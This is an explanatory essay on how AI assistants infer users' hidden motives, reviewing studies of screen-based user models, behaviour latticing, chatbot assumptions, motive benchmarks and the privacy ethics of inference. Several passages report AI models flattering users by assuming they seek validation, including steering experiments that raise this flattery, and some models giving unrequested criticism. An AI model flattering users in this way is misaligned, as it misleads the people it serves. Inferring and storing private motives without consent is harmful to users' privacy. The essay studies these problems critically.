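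Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a similar result about ordinary bias. Suppose a restaurant serves Owen a good meal 80% of the time, but he is so gloomy that he registers only half of the good meals as good, and so comes to believe that the restaurant is good 40% of the time. An unbiased diner at a restaurant that is good 40% of the time would come to believe the same thing and return just as often. Someone who sees only where people eat can never tell the two diners apart, however long the record. In the team's simulations, classification programs given only the choices were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

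An observer who also saw how the meals turned out could tell them apart, so the limit applies only when the observer sees nothing but choices. Active tests can also help. Biechy and colleagues studied a different bias, in which people discount whatever contradicts their existing beliefs. They show that an observer can detect it by making an option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the person gives up on it. In simulation, this took 16 forced failures, which they consider far too disruptive for real users. The same test can also miss the gloomy diner. They add that systems should never fabricate outcomes to test people.

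### What psychological assumptions cost

People judge one another's motives every day and often agree, so the problem cannot be hopeless in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. Even a very weak one, that people do not systematically work against their own goals, is enough to rule out the perverse Mara.

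The harder disputes are between explanations that both pass such a test. Forgetting a colleague and resenting him are both normal, so an assistant needs more specific assumptions to tell them apart, such as how carefully Mara makes lists. If those assumptions are wrong, the inference will be wrong too. Suppose the assistant takes her for a careful list-maker (τ = 1) when she is a careless one (τ = 5). After two independent omissions, it will put the chance of a grudge at 64%, when the correct figure is 15%.

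Researchers disagree about how much errors in the assumed link between goals and behaviour usually distort the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in this assumption can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that arbitrarily small errors can have large effects, but finds that this requires a contrived case that is unlikely in practice. Under some further conditions, the error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. In its experiments across several biases and environments, better models of people consistently led to more accurate inferences.

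These results are compatible because one concerns what can happen and the other what tends to happen. Together they support using psychology to interpret behaviour. But an assistant usually can't check whether such an interpretation is wrong about a particular user, because it would already need to know the user's motive.

Even with better data, someone would still have to decide which of a person's actions count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and note that people can change their minds about whether their own choices were rational. A developer who builds one set of assumptions into an assistant applies them to all its users, including those whose families or colleagues would interpret the same act differently.

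### When the person is hiding the motive

Mara has so far done nothing to mislead anyone. But a person with a motive they could not admit has a reason to mislead, and the obvious way is to act as someone with a respectable motive would. If Mara knows that leaving the colleague off will look petty, she may do it only as often as a manager without a grudge would, which is 15% of the time. The omission is then equally likely with or without a grudge, so it is not evidence of one, and the probability of a grudge stays at 10% however many lists the assistant reads.

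Some managers hide a grudge less well than this. If half of those with a grudge hide it perfectly and the other half don't try, then as a group they leave the colleague off 37.5% of the time. A single omission then raises the probability of a grudge to 22% instead of 31%.

Some people overcompensate. If managers with a grudge were so anxious to seem fair that they left the colleague off only 5% of the time, an invitation would be very slight evidence of a grudge, raising the probability from 10% to 11%. But under Bayes' rule, if one choice makes a grudge more likely, the other must make it less likely, because the average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how often each choice occurs, has to equal the prior. An assistant that had to commit to its likelihoods before seeing the list could therefore not count both choices against Mara, and so would avoid the objection to Hanson's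 hidden-motive stories.

Concealment also differs from the poker problem because people can adapt to being observed. Once they learn that a cue gives them away, they can avoid it, and the cue stops working. But a manager who hides her grudge completely, by never doing anything a fair-minded person wouldn't do, has also given up acting on it. People who want both the result and a good reputation will tend to act on the motive where nobody is looking or where the act has an innocent explanation.

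### Public and private behaviour

An observer can compare how people act in public and in private. Suppose that generous people give to charity 80% of the time whether or not anyone is watching, while people who want to look generous give 80% of the time in public and 20% in private. If the two types are equally common, a public gift leaves the probability that the person is generous at 50%. An anonymous gift raises it to 80%, and an anonymous refusal lowers it to 20%.

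Cognitive scientists have built this kind of reasoning into models of people who care what others believe about them. In the simplest form, the value of an act to the person is

what it achieves + w × what observers will conclude about the person

where w is how much the person cares about their opinion. To work out the last part, the person has to run the observer's inference in their own head. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, applied such a model to a British game show in which two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If one steals and the other splits, the thief takes everything. The model includes three ordinary motives: wanting money, not wanting to take more than a fair share, and not wanting to end up with less than the other player. Each has a counterpart about reputation,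 such as wanting the audience to think one isn't greedy.

When a player chose to split, people watching thought he cared more about fairness and also more about looking fair. The model's inferences were very similar. Houlihan and colleagues were studying how people interpret the players, not whether those interpretations are correct. An observer who sees one televised choice has little way to tell how much of it was for the audience.

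In *Taking others for granted*, Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg had 99 people play a character on the way to a work meeting. Another character had asked the player to deliver an item, such as a letter, to a friend. The player chose between three roads, which differed in what the other character would learn. The long road made it obvious that the player had delivered the item but meant missing the meeting, and the short road made it obvious that the player hadn't delivered it. On the middle road, the player could deliver the item or not, and the other character would never know which.

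Players put their own punctuality first much more often when that character was absent. They delivered the item 50% of the time when the character already trusted them, compared with 79% when trust was moderate and 77% when it was low. When the character's opinion was impossible to change, deliveries fell to 63%, from 79% when it was easy to change. A model with no concern for reputation explained 25% of the variation in choices, and adding that concern raised this to 62%. The full model still described half the players poorly, and nobody's pay depended on their choices. But the pattern suggests that Mara's behaviour towards people whose opinion of her is already settled may reveal more about her motives than her behaviour towards the chief executive does.

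Many players also took the middle road and delivered the item, although doing so made them miss part of the meeting and earned them no credit. That is hard to explain by reputation alone. Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), however, argue from earlier experiments in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* that people mainly pursue their own interests so long as they can appear fair to others and even to themselves.

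The average effect of an audience is modest. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers and found a correlation of 0.141 between being observable and behaving generously or helpfully, so observability accounted for about 2% of the variation. The effect was stronger in laboratories and when decisions affected how others would treat the person. Some of the studies used only pictures of watching eyes, so the average probably understates the effect of a real audience.

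Individual studies can show much more about motives. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* describes an experiment in which the share of students who volunteered for charity rose from 25% to 50% when their classmates could see. If the audience put nobody off, about half of the public volunteers would not have volunteered without it. But this result describes the class as a whole, so to find out whether a particular volunteer is one of them, someone would have to see what she does when her classmates are not there.

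In *Virtue Discounting*, Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023) found across 14 studies with 9,360 participants that people rate someone who does good in public as less virtuous than someone who does it in private, mainly because they assume the public act has less principled motives. This judgment is reasonable on average, but it is unfair to people who would have done the same thing in private.

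Even private behaviour can mislead about motive, because people also want to think well of themselves. *It’s not you (well, it is a bit you), it’s me* describes "reluctant altruists", who give to protect their self-image and stop when they have a good excuse, such as a charity's high overheads. It can also be hard to say what counts as private. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, points out that players in a typical anonymous experiment know each other's choices but not each other's names, so they may still feel watched.

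An assistant may be able to make this comparison better than most people can, because it can see both the private draft and the version that gets sent. Suppose Mara leaves the colleague off a draft she has shown to nobody, then adds him to the version she sends her boss. She might have forgotten him and noticed when she reread the list, but forgetting would be a poor explanation if the same thing happened with several unrelated lists. The comparison works only while she thinks of the draft as private. Once she realises that the assistant draws conclusions from her drafts, she may start including him in the first version.

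## How accurately current AI systems infer motives

An assistant would have to pick a few relevant moments out of weeks of unrelated activity to notice that Mara keeps leaving one colleague out of her drafts. Researchers have built prototypes that try to do this using recordings of people's screens, and others have examined what chatbots assume about a user from a single message. The reported accuracy figures are high, but many are based on ratings by users, who may be unable or unwilling to confirm a hidden motive.

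### General User Models

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes screenshots while a person works and turns them into a collection of plain-English statements about that person, called a General User Model. One AI model transcribes the screenshots. A second generates the statements, each with an explanation of what supports it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. If the screen shows an invitation to a friend's wedding, the statement that the user is invited gets full confidence, while the guess that he needs to buy or rent a suit gets 4.

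When the program receives a new statement, it looks up related older ones and revises them. In one example, it has a statement that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. The user later sends some recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The program merges the two observations into a statement that ice cream recipes regularly distract him, with a confidence of 10.

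In the first test, 18 people gave the program their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They marked 76% as accurate, including all those with the highest confidence. But as Shaikh and colleagues point out, a program can score well by stating the obvious, for example that the user is using a computer. Two simpler versions that could not look up older statements were about as accurate (73% and 74%). One fairly confident statement, which the program had taken from a phishing email, described an interest the participant didn't have.

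The confidence scores matter for hidden motives because an assistant should treat a 31% chance of a grudge differently from a 99% chance. Shaikh and colleagues checked them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. The email test gave 0.17, but a program that assigned 76% to every statement would have scored 0.18. In a second test, five people ran the program on their screens for five days and marked 79% of its statements as accurate. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a program would get by assigning 50% to everything. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much, but the scores were still a poor guide to how likely a given statement was to be true.

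### How behaviour latticing works

Most statements in a General User Model describe what a person does. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-stage program for inferring why the person does it, and gives the inversion problem as a reason for making such inferences.

An AI model first transcribes the screenshots and summarises what the user did, and a further prompt turns this into a list of observations. For example, a user asks ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretically grounded, then tells it to stop because the result is "too pretentious". Zhao and colleagues describe observations as factual, but they already include some interpretation, because the prompt also asks the model to infer what the user thinks and feels from actions such as pausing, deleting text and switching between windows.

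Next, a model takes all the observations from one day, groups those that conflict or form a pattern, and writes an explanation for each group. Zhao and colleagues call these explanations, which are inferences about the user's motives, "insights". One observation can support several insights, and these overlapping links give the lattice its name. For example, a researcher's administrative chores may suggest that she is overcommitted if she has also volunteered for extra lab duties, or that she is procrastinating if she has left a lot of important work unfinished.

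In the last stage, the model does the same with the daily insights, looking for themes that recur across days, themes that appear only in certain situations, and contradictions. It infers that the user with the pretentious draft wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible. The program records where each insight applies and which observations support it.

This method can connect behaviours that seem to have little in common. It linked one participant's habits of checking Instagram likes, competitive programming rankings and other people's salaries, and produced the insight that he often judges himself by external measures. He knew about all three habits but would not have connected them. Owen's evenings spent on his classmates' posts could lead to a similar insight.

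But the procedure leaves out much of what Bayes' rule requires. The model is asked for at least three insights from each day's observations and encouraged to look for contradictions, even if the day contained none worth explaining. It is not asked how often people without the motive behave the same way, or which other motives would explain the behaviour equally well. The insights also have no confidence scores. If Mara left her colleague off two lists, a model looking for patterns could easily find one, even if she had copied the second list from the first.

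### How users rated the results

In the first test, nine graduate students and research assistants in computer science recorded their screens for at least four days. They then rated statements from behaviour latticing and from a General User Model on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Across 174 ratings, they agreed more that the behaviour latticing statements revealed something important about who they were (1.17, compared with −0.37 for the General User Model), but rated them as somewhat less accurate (1.30, compared with 1.72).

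Zhao and colleagues conclude that the insights were deeper without being less accurate, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With only nine participants, that is weak evidence of equal accuracy, and another standard test in their appendix did find a significant difference (p = 0.04). A small loss of accuracy would not be surprising, since the insights are harder to get right. It is easy to be right that a participant uses a particular timer website, and harder to be right about the insight for the same participant, which was that productivity tools signal an intention to work but don't always direct what the participant does.

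Interviews with users revealed more serious errors. In one insight, the program described a conflict between a participant's research and the time he spent cooking with friends, and treated it as harmful. He agreed that the two were in tension but not that this was bad, although the insight had made him wonder whether he had a problem. The program had identified a real conflict but misjudged which preferences he endorsed. Another participant had recorded her screen during spring break, and in several insights the program mistook her behaviour that week for her character. A third thought some insights read as "dramatized".

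The second test concerned Dawn, an assistant that uses the insights to decide how to help. Twelve other students recorded their screens. Dawn formed insights from the first three days of recordings, identified tasks from the last day and proposed actions for each task. The students rated these proposals and those of an ordinary assistant that had only the context of the task, such as that the user was writing a grant proposal with her adviser. For a report on AI and social media, the ordinary assistant offered to write an outline. Dawn had inferred that the student switched between websites to cope with difficult work, so it offered to divide the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks.

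The students rated 140 proposed actions, half from each assistant, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's actions averaged 4.60 for meeting the students' underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the other assistant's. Both sets averaged 4.87 for usefulness with the immediate task.

Personal information seems to have made the proposals fit better, but the test can't show that the motives were responsible. The ordinary assistant was given neither the insights nor anything in their place, so a fairer comparison would have given it a General User Model. The choice of tasks also favored Dawn, because the test included only those where a language model had predicted that knowing the user would make a large difference. And an action can meet a need even if the explanation behind it is wrong. For example, a student with a long report to write may welcome smaller tasks and regular breaks, whatever her reason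 for switching between websites.

### What a user's agreement proves

Both research teams measured accuracy by asking the people described. One problem with this is the Barnum (or Forer) effect, which psychologists have studied since 1949. People tend to accept vague, general personality descriptions as specially true of themselves. According to *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024), they find such statements insightful when they are inclined to accept positive feedback about themselves. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people also judged fictitious AI predictions about themselves to be more valid, personal and useful when the predictions were positive.

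In the studies of the General User Model and behaviour latticing, participants rated only statements drawn from their own data, so we don't know how they would have rated statements about a stranger. More than once, participants compared the General User Model to a BuzzFeed personality test. Another wrote, apparently as praise, that people should use it "instead of asking for zodiac signs or MBTIs" (the MBTI is a popular personality questionnaire). Some of the insights from behaviour latticing would fit many students, for example that one student delays important applications until the deadline, or that another wants to engage deeply with academic material but relies on AI when she is short of time.

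The Barnum effect is unlikely to explain all of the apparent accuracy. Many of the insights were unflattering, participants rejected some of them, and the one about likes, rankings and salaries is too specific to fit everyone. The researchers could have measured the effect by mixing in unlabelled insights about other participants. If people had rated the insights about others at 1.1 for accuracy and those about themselves at 1.3, most of the apparent accuracy would have come from statements that fit almost anyone.

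Even with that control, a user's answer would be better evidence about some motives than others. The man who wanted a quiet restaurant can confirm that he was thinking of his father's hearing. But someone with a motive they could not admit has a reason to mark a correct statement as wrong, especially if researchers will see the answer. Participants in the latticing study could also pause the recording whenever they liked, so the program may never have received the most embarrassing evidence.

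Unrecognised motives are harder still to verify, because nobody can confirm them by looking inward. One of Dawn's users thought a therapist would need several meetings to reach one of its insights. That insight may have been a real discovery or a plausible story that the user found easy to accept. In the choice-blindness experiments, after all, people gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

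User agreement can be almost useless as a measure of accuracy when people deny true statements about their motives and accept false ones. In an invented example, a system makes 100 statements about hidden motives, and 60 are true. If users admit to half of the true ones and accept 40% of the false ones because they sound plausible, they will agree with 46 statements. At the same rates, they would agree with 42 if only 20 were true. The system could therefore become three times as accurate with almost no change in how often users agree with it.

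Better models may not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the insights. Later models may well interpret behaviour more accurately, but they may also write more convincing explanations when they are wrong, and either change would raise users' ratings.

### What chatbots assume from a single message

An assistant can form a view of a user's motives from their messages alone. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to state their assumptions about a user before replying. In the open-ended version, the model lists three possible "mental models" of the user and gives each a probability. One person admitted to parking in spaces reserved for groups such as expectant mothers and asked whether it was really a big deal. GPT-4o gave a 50% probability to annoyance at the reserved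 spaces and 20% to resentment of social rules. It gave the remaining 30% to a motive few people would state themselves, that the person suspected they were in the wrong and wanted reassurance.

In the structured version, the model scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine scales. These include how much the user is seeking validation, emotional support or information, and how right the user is.

The team tried the open-ended version on 500 messages from each of several collections. Three contained requests for personal advice, messages about conflicts with other people, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For these three, "validation" appeared in 26% of the assumptions on average, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase. For a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the most common phrases mainly concerned creative writing.

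To check the structured scores, three annotators rated 90 of the messages on the same nine scales. If they thought one message was seeking validation and another was not, the largest models would give the first a higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the annotators couldn't know the writers' motives either, so this figure measures how far the models agree with the annotators.

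The assumptions also appear to affect how much a model flatters the user. Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a score, such as validation-seeking, from a model's internal activity as it processes a message. Each probe picks out a direction in that activity. The team then added a multiple of the direction while the model was writing its reply:

steered activity = original activity + α × direction

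A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. The team expected six of the nine assumptions to increase flattery, including that the user wants validation and that the user is right. Strengthening these six made replies more validating, with a few exceptions among the probes, and weakening them made replies less validating. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help also reduced validation. Steering flattery directly lowered the overall quality of replies much more than steering the assumptions did.

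These results are good evidence that the directions influence flattery. It is less certain that they represent assumptions about the user, because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, they could instead represent wording that often accompanies requests for reassurance. Cheng and colleagues also predicted that a model would flatter less if it assumed the user wanted objectivity, but this prediction failed, and its replies became more hedged. Steering had only weak effects on whether models went along with users' factual mistakes.

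Asking a model to state its assumptions in a structured form before replying sometimes increased flattery. A developer who has an assistant reason explicitly about a user's motives could therefore make its help worse, even if the user never sees the reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the models' assumption that users seek validation to training on conversations between people, who expect different things from one another than from software. They showed crowdworkers the same messages in two settings. For 50 posts from the Reddit forum, 68% of answers named emotional support or reassurance as the main thing the writer wanted from other people, while 54% named it as the main thing to expect from an AI. For messages written to seek validation indirectly, the figures were 94% and 58%. Crowdworkers expected objective information more often from an AI than from a person, though most answers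 about the AI still named support. The models' average validation-seeking scores were above 0.72 for both sets of messages.

The two groups of crowdworkers answered slightly different questions, however. One group named the kind of support they would expect from an AI, and the other named the kind the writer was seeking. A person can want reassurance from a chatbot without expecting to get it. Objective information is also the more respectable answer, much as "more meaningful content" was for Owen.

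### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid depending on users' ratings by using test questions with set answers. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) has 600 multiple-choice questions about people's motives and behaviour in 200 scenarios. GPT-4o scored highest of the models tested, with 81% correct. The correct answers were the ones human judges agreed on, so a model could get full marks by sharing the judges' assumptions about people, including any that were wrong. The people in the scenarios were also either invented or reconstructed from blog posts and product reviews.

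Newer models can judge motives more charitably than people do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave four Claude models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he didn't provide. When the doctor reported the colleague, all four models attributed more concern for others and less self-interest to the doctor than human readers did. They also rated his wish to harm the colleague lower, by 0.08 to 1.71 points on a six-point scale, depending on the model and on whom the doctor told.

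A similar story concerned an insurance employee whose colleagues had misled customers. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. At most 1% of answers from Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, mentioned such a wish. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the model's rate rose to between 55% and 93%. No human participants read that version, so it is unclear whether the model's rate was too high.

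The low malice ratings might mean that the model detects malice internally but has learned not to report it. Wu and Shi tested this with probes on the doctor's story and found no sign of it. Gemma's internal signal for malice was about as weak as its ratings, though its ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than the internal signals. The study can't show whether people or models are closer to the truth, because a fictional doctor has no true motive. But it suggests that an assistant would be slow to infer a grudge from Mara's guest lists alone, and much quicker once it had read her emails about the stolen credit.

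The lattice is less charitable and tends to find problems in an ordinary week. The instructions may explain some of the difference, since Zhao and colleagues asked for tensions and contradictions, while Wu and Shi asked for ratings of a single act. If so, developers could make an assistant more or less suspicious of its users by rewording a prompt.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tests motive inference with pairs of messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, but one opening shows that the sender wants recognition and the other that the sender wants criticism. In a harder version, the opening only implies the wish, by mentioning that the object is a birthday present for the sender's mother or is going into a portfolio. Probes on six small open models identified the implied wish 87–95% of the time,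 compared with 65% for a method that used only the words in the message.

Three of the six models often failed to act on what the probes could detect. Even when the opening made the wish for recognition explicit, they offered unrequested feedback in 35–43% of their replies. An unhelpful reply therefore doesn't prove that the model missed the motive. This error is the opposite of the one Cheng and colleagues found, since these models gave criticism to people who wanted praise. The labels are Kwon's own, though, and someone making a present for their mother might want to hear about its flaws first.

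Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested models on goals that leave no room for such disagreement. They generated 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a certain arrangement, and withheld some of the user's goals. Each model saw the user's intended plan and had to work out the missing goals. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44% and 75% of them, depending on the type of problem. It named the complete set without adding any wrong ones in 15–56% of cases. None of the models asked questions unless the prompt told them to, though asking greatly improved the results in some types of problem.

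A second language model played the user and answered those questions with full knowledge of the goals. Neither it nor Kwon's senders had a reason to lie. A test of undisclosable motives would need people who know what they want and have a reason to hide it. Researchers could ask volunteers to plan a dinner with an assistant's help and secretly pay half of them to keep a particular guest away without being found out. They could then measure how often the assistant suspected the paid volunteers, and how often it wrongly suspected those who left someone out for an innocent reason, such as a shortage of chairs.

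## When inferring a motive violates privacy

Suppose the assistant correctly concludes that Mara resents her colleague. She may still object, because she never told the assistant and never would have. She might object to anyone drawing the conclusion at all, or only to what happens afterwards, such as how long the company keeps a record of it and who else finds out.

### Guesses nobody acts on

People often guess at one another's motives, usually without doing anything wrong. A guest who sees Mara hovering near the top table may suspect that she wants to sit there, and hardly anyone would say he has violated her privacy. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) argues that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy, which would explain why the guest hasn't violated Mara's. In Mainz's example, Smith tells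 Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this means his kidneys don't work properly. Smith may not want Tom to know about his kidneys, but Tom learned about the dialysis from Smith and about the reasons for it from a textbook, so Mainz cannot see where a violation could have occurred. He cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that a person can violate someone's privacy by looking or listening, but not "by simply knowing something about him".

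The philosophers Rumbold and Wilson disagree in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*. In their example, which Mainz discusses, an actress named Annabel posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to hide. A researcher notices the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think that people can give up a right only intentionally, so Annabel still had a right to privacy about the disorder. They therefore accept that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and set out to deduce the disorder from her anecdotes, knowing that she wanted it kept private, he would infringe her right even if he told nobody.

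Mainz replies that such a duty would be absurd in ordinary life. Suppose Tim knows that the type of pickup truck a person owns predicts how they vote, and his neighbour Jones wants to keep his politics private. Tim would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones started talking about his new truck.

That reply works well for people, who often can't help drawing a conclusion. It is less convincing for software, because developers choose much of what a program looks for. The behaviour latticing program produces at least three explanations of a user's day because its prompt contains an instruction to do so, which its developers could delete. They couldn't prevent every inference this way, since language models also seem to form some assumptions about users without being instructed to.

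A belief might wrong someone even if it violates no right to privacy. Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, describe a man with a long history of drinking who has been sober for eight months. At a reception he resists the temptation to drink, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells the wine, and he can see that she thinks he has started drinking again. He understands why she thinks so, but it still hurts. Basu and Schroeder think she wrongs him by believing it. An apology for not asking first, or for letting her suspicion show, would seem insincere if she still believed he had been drinking.

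Basu and Schroeder consider two objections to the claim that a belief can wrong someone. The first is that people don't control their beliefs and so can't do wrong by having them. The second is that nobody owes an apology for believing what the evidence supports. They answer both by arguing that moral considerations help determine what a person is justified in believing. On this view, the smell of wine might be enough evidence for a belief about a stranger's jacket but not for the belief that one's husband has relapsed.

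*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues that a person who reasons badly is open to criticism but typically wrongs nobody by doing so. The paper distinguishes the claim that beliefs can wrong people from the claim that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. A developer could accept only the second claim and require more evidence before an assistant records that a user holds a grudge than before it records that they like Italian food.

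A system that holds only a probability might not wrong the person it concerns. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that beliefs can wrong people but degrees of confidence cannot, partly because someone who forms a belief treats the question as closed. An assistant that gives Mara a 31% chance of having a grudge has left the question open. If it stores "Mara resents him" with no confidence score, as behaviour latticing would, it is closer to the wife's position. Whether or not software can have beliefs, the entry works much like one, because the assistant will treat the question as settled when it next uses the entry.

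Doxastic wronging explains only some of the possible objections to an inference. Its most persuasive examples involve false or prejudiced beliefs. Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, for instance, begins with a man in a restaurant who mistakes a fellow diner for a waiter. If Mara really does resent her colleague, the assistant has not misjudged her, but she objects to its knowing, which is a complaint about privacy.

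### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is the theory that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, it may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist, developed it as an alternative to treating privacy as secrecy. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, because patients are supposed to tell doctors such things. The doctor would violate her privacy if he repeated them to her employer.

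Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information with five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. Suppose Mara emails a friend to complain about the stolen credit and expects the friend to keep the complaint in confidence. If the assistant then uses the email to plan a company dinner, the information has reached a new recipient and is being used outside the original terms.

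The theory also applies to information that is inferred rather than shared. Nissenbaum's "data food chain" is the process by which companies derive revealing facts from mundane ones. People may accept that the retailer Target has a list of their purchases and still be shocked that it has worked out they are pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that information about a pregnancy has its own norms, however a company obtains it. She therefore rejects the assumption, which companies tend to make, that permission to hold purchase records extends to whatever those records imply. She compares this to defending a fertiliser bomb on the grounds that each ingredient is harmless. The danger of the product sometimes justifies stricter rules for the ingredients. In 2011, American regulators proposed requiring buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate to register.

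Mainz would therefore consider an inference from Mara's calendar and email legitimate if the assistant had permission to read them. Nissenbaum would disagree, because that permission doesn't settle whether the assistant should know about a grudge.

Nissenbaum's theory gives clear answers where the norms are clear, but people have had little time to develop norms for AI assistants. She concedes that with new technology there may be no established norm for comparison. In that case she would weigh the interests of the people affected, wider values such as fairness, and the purposes of the setting. One possible model for an assistant is a personal secretary. Managers expect a good secretary to notice that they would like to sit beside the chief executive, and to arrange it discreetly. By that standard, the assistant may infer Mara's wish for the seat. But managers would soon fire a secretary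 who kept a file of their grudges and let an advertising agency use it.

### What changes when a company does the guessing

The guest who noticed Mara near the top table will probably have forgotten it by spring, but an entry in an assistant's user model lasts until it is deleted. The assistant can also combine what Mara tells her friends with what she does at work, while the guest sees only one side of her.

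Mara can guess at the guest's motives in return, and can see from his face that he suspects something. She can't do either with software. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places. People in the street can see which passers-by are looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a camera. This is her reply to defenders of the cameras, who argue that any passer-by could have seen the same things.

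A kind act can also become objectionable when it is done at scale. Rumbold and Wilson begin with Samaritans Radar, a web app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. The app monitored the public tweets of everyone its users followed for signs of emotional distress. A friend who noticed such a tweet and got in touch would deserve thanks. But the app monitored people who had never agreed to it, and could have helped a bully as easily as a friend. Samaritans suspended it within two weeks, after many complaints.

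Mainz thinks his principle applies equally when a machine draws the inference, but he mentions an exception that may leave many companies unprotected. Suppose Tom had asked about the dialysis to find out about Smith's kidneys, knowing that Smith didn't realise what his answer would reveal. Mainz says we might then think Tom got the information by deception, so the principle would not protect him. A company is in much the same position if it invites people to connect their email for help with scheduling, knowing that it will also learn about their rivalries.

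Mainz observes that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what users share online. But they may not foresee a particular inference. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users struggled to anticipate what a language model could infer from a piece of text.

### How users judge inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues adapted the General User Model to work from exported conversations and showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what it could infer from their own chat histories. In their example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can still send a client some work that evening. The model infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, 215 in total. Participants chose half of these because they stood out, and the model chose the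 rest because they were especially sensitive.

The average comfort rating was about 4 out of 5, and participants were generally more curious than distressed. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Participants were least comfortable with the 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which had an average rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but not surprising.

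Participants rated 22 inferences as inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 15 as accurate but uncomfortable. One of the inaccurate inferences treated a detail in a job advertisement, which the participant had pasted into a chat, as a fact about the participant. One of the accurate ones was about legal records that related to a participant's gender identity. The man whose wife wrongly thinks he has been drinking has a complaint about an inaccurate inference, and Mara would have one about an accurate inference.

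Many of the participants' reasons fit contextual integrity. Twelve participants objected to inferences that fell outside what they mainly used ChatGPT for. One used it for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Participants also cared a great deal about who would use an inference and for what, especially if it concerned a relationship. The table gives their average comfort with three uses on a scale from 1 to 5.

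| | ChatGPT, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target ads | Third-party tools, to take actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |

Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with ChatGPT but not with advertisers or outside tools. The study covered advertisers only in connection with ads and outside tools only in connection with actions, so its results can't separate objections to the recipient from objections to the use. About half of the participants also found the idea of action-taking tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising. Still, an assistant that infers a user's grudge against a colleague has made an inference about a relationship, and using it to send invitations through an outside events service would be the kind of use participants liked least.

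The ratings probably understate how people would feel about motives they could not admit. Participants volunteered to upload their chat histories to a research tool, and people with an embarrassing secret in their chats would be less likely to do that. Participants were also unusually familiar with AI, and 15 of the 18 used it daily. The choice of inferences had the opposite effect, since half were included because the program considered them sensitive. But none of the program's six categories was specifically about motives, and it could infer only from what people had been willing to discuss with ChatGPT.

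High comfort also doesn't show that users consented. Much of the discomfort came from surprise, so a company could keep users comfortable by never showing them what it has inferred, at least until they came across the inference somewhere else.

### Advertising based on chats

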